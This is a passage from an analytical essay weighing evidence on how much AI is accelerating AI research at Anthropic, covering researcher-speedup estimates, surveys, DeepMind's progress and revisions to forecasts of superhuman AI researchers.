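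The objection weakens the February 2027 median, which depends on AI's own part being 1.7. The straight-line forecast of July or September 2027 depends on the overall pace, so it still holds as long as experimental compute keeps growing quickly. Anthropic could settle much of the question by including the growth of its experimental compute in the analysis McCandlish promised, though it might consider that number confidential.

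### How much faster researchers really are

Another objection is that AI would have to make researchers implausibly fast. Cotra explains that overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress.

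Cotra estimates a required speedup of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the first step. She raises this to about ten times, with a wide margin of error, because new ideas also become harder to find. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff.

The table applies the same arithmetic in reverse, calculating the overall speedup from different estimates of how much faster researchers work. It does not adjust for ideas becoming harder to find.

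| Researchers' speedup | Where the figure comes from | Overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | Tadepalli's conversion of an OpenAI survey | 1.07 to 1.09 times |
| 2 times | Kwa's lower limit for Anthropic | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 7 times | The figure in Tadepalli's first explainer | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff's own reports | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Tadepalli no longer believes the sevenfold figure. By his calculation, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 98% of them than give up the AI. He assumes that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people. A sevenfold speedup is then worth about 50 times as many people, and losing 98% leaves one researcher in 50. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade.

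OpenAI did ask its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli uses the same assumptions to convert this to a speedup of about 1.3. He calculates that this speedup would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. That is slightly more than in the table because his model differs from Cotra's simple one.

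The survey is limited evidence about Anthropic because it covers another company and measures the gain over GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that was already useful. The total benefit of AI must therefore be larger than 1.3. But that baseline suits a question about how much progress has sped up since late 2025, which makes the low answer harder to dismiss.

Self-reports also have problems. Anthropic's staff gave their figures through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, and that people who claim to be 12 times as productive would hesitate to claim a 1,100% increase in productivity. His own explainer took eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full working week without it, which is a fivefold speedup. But he doesn't think that holds for the rest of his work.

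In July, Kwa (2026) had instead estimated the speedup from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding AI alone makes researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI may write longer or poorer code. If he is right, Tadepalli's figure of 1.3 is too low for Anthropic. But a speedup of two is still well below the four to six that Cotra calculates is needed for a 1.7-fold overall speedup, even before ideas become harder to find.

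The benchmark scores point to a larger effect than any evidence on individual researchers except their own reports. That conflict could mean that AI's part is well below 1.7, or that the simple formulas underestimate the benefit of better experiments. METR saw non-public evidence on this, which is a reason not to assume the lower figure.

### What Google DeepMind's return suggests

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. If better internal AI were now the main driver of progress, the companies with it should be pulling away from their rivals. About six months earlier, Google's public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models have since done very well on benchmarks, yet its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

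This counts somewhat against a large speedup from AI, but public models are weak evidence. METR's estimate is based partly on three models that Anthropic hadn't released, and Tadepalli accepts that Google is probably still behind on internal models. Google could also catch up in other ways, such as by spending more on training. The return of DeepMind is better evidence against the leader's advantage already being permanent than against Anthropic's acceleration.

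### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's strongest objection applies to TED-AI. METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research, but not whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research can quickly become better than experts in law, medicine or management. People with long timelines often expect a delay at this point, because developers would need data from those fields that they can't produce in a laboratory.

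He claims only that METR's findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects the delay, not that the delay is certain. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI then has a 70% chance of following before that deadline, its overall chance by the chain rule is 49%, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If TED-AI has only a 30% chance of following in time, its overall chance is 21%, even though the forecaster fully accepts METR's findings about research.

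The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers to solve such problems quickly. That may be true, but it comes from the model, and METR's measurements at Anthropic don't test it. A forecaster should therefore revise the SAR date more confidently than the TED-AI date.

### How much the news should have changed

Zvi thinks the revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He considers superintelligence in 2027 possible but objects to treating it as the default. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

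He also thinks that many people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. These figures cover the overall pace. If AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, as METR guessed, its part would have been about 1.4 and 1.5 times. Someone who had believed Anthropic's figures would have had much less to revise in November. METR added independent confirmation, results from newer models and an estimate of AI's share.

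A forecaster who had discounted those numbers because Anthropic published them about itself had good reason to change her forecast when METR largely agreed with them. But she should also ask which of her other assumptions she had kept because she distrusted the company. Zvi's estimates for SAR differ from the AI Futures Project's by perhaps a year, while Lifland moved his median by three years.
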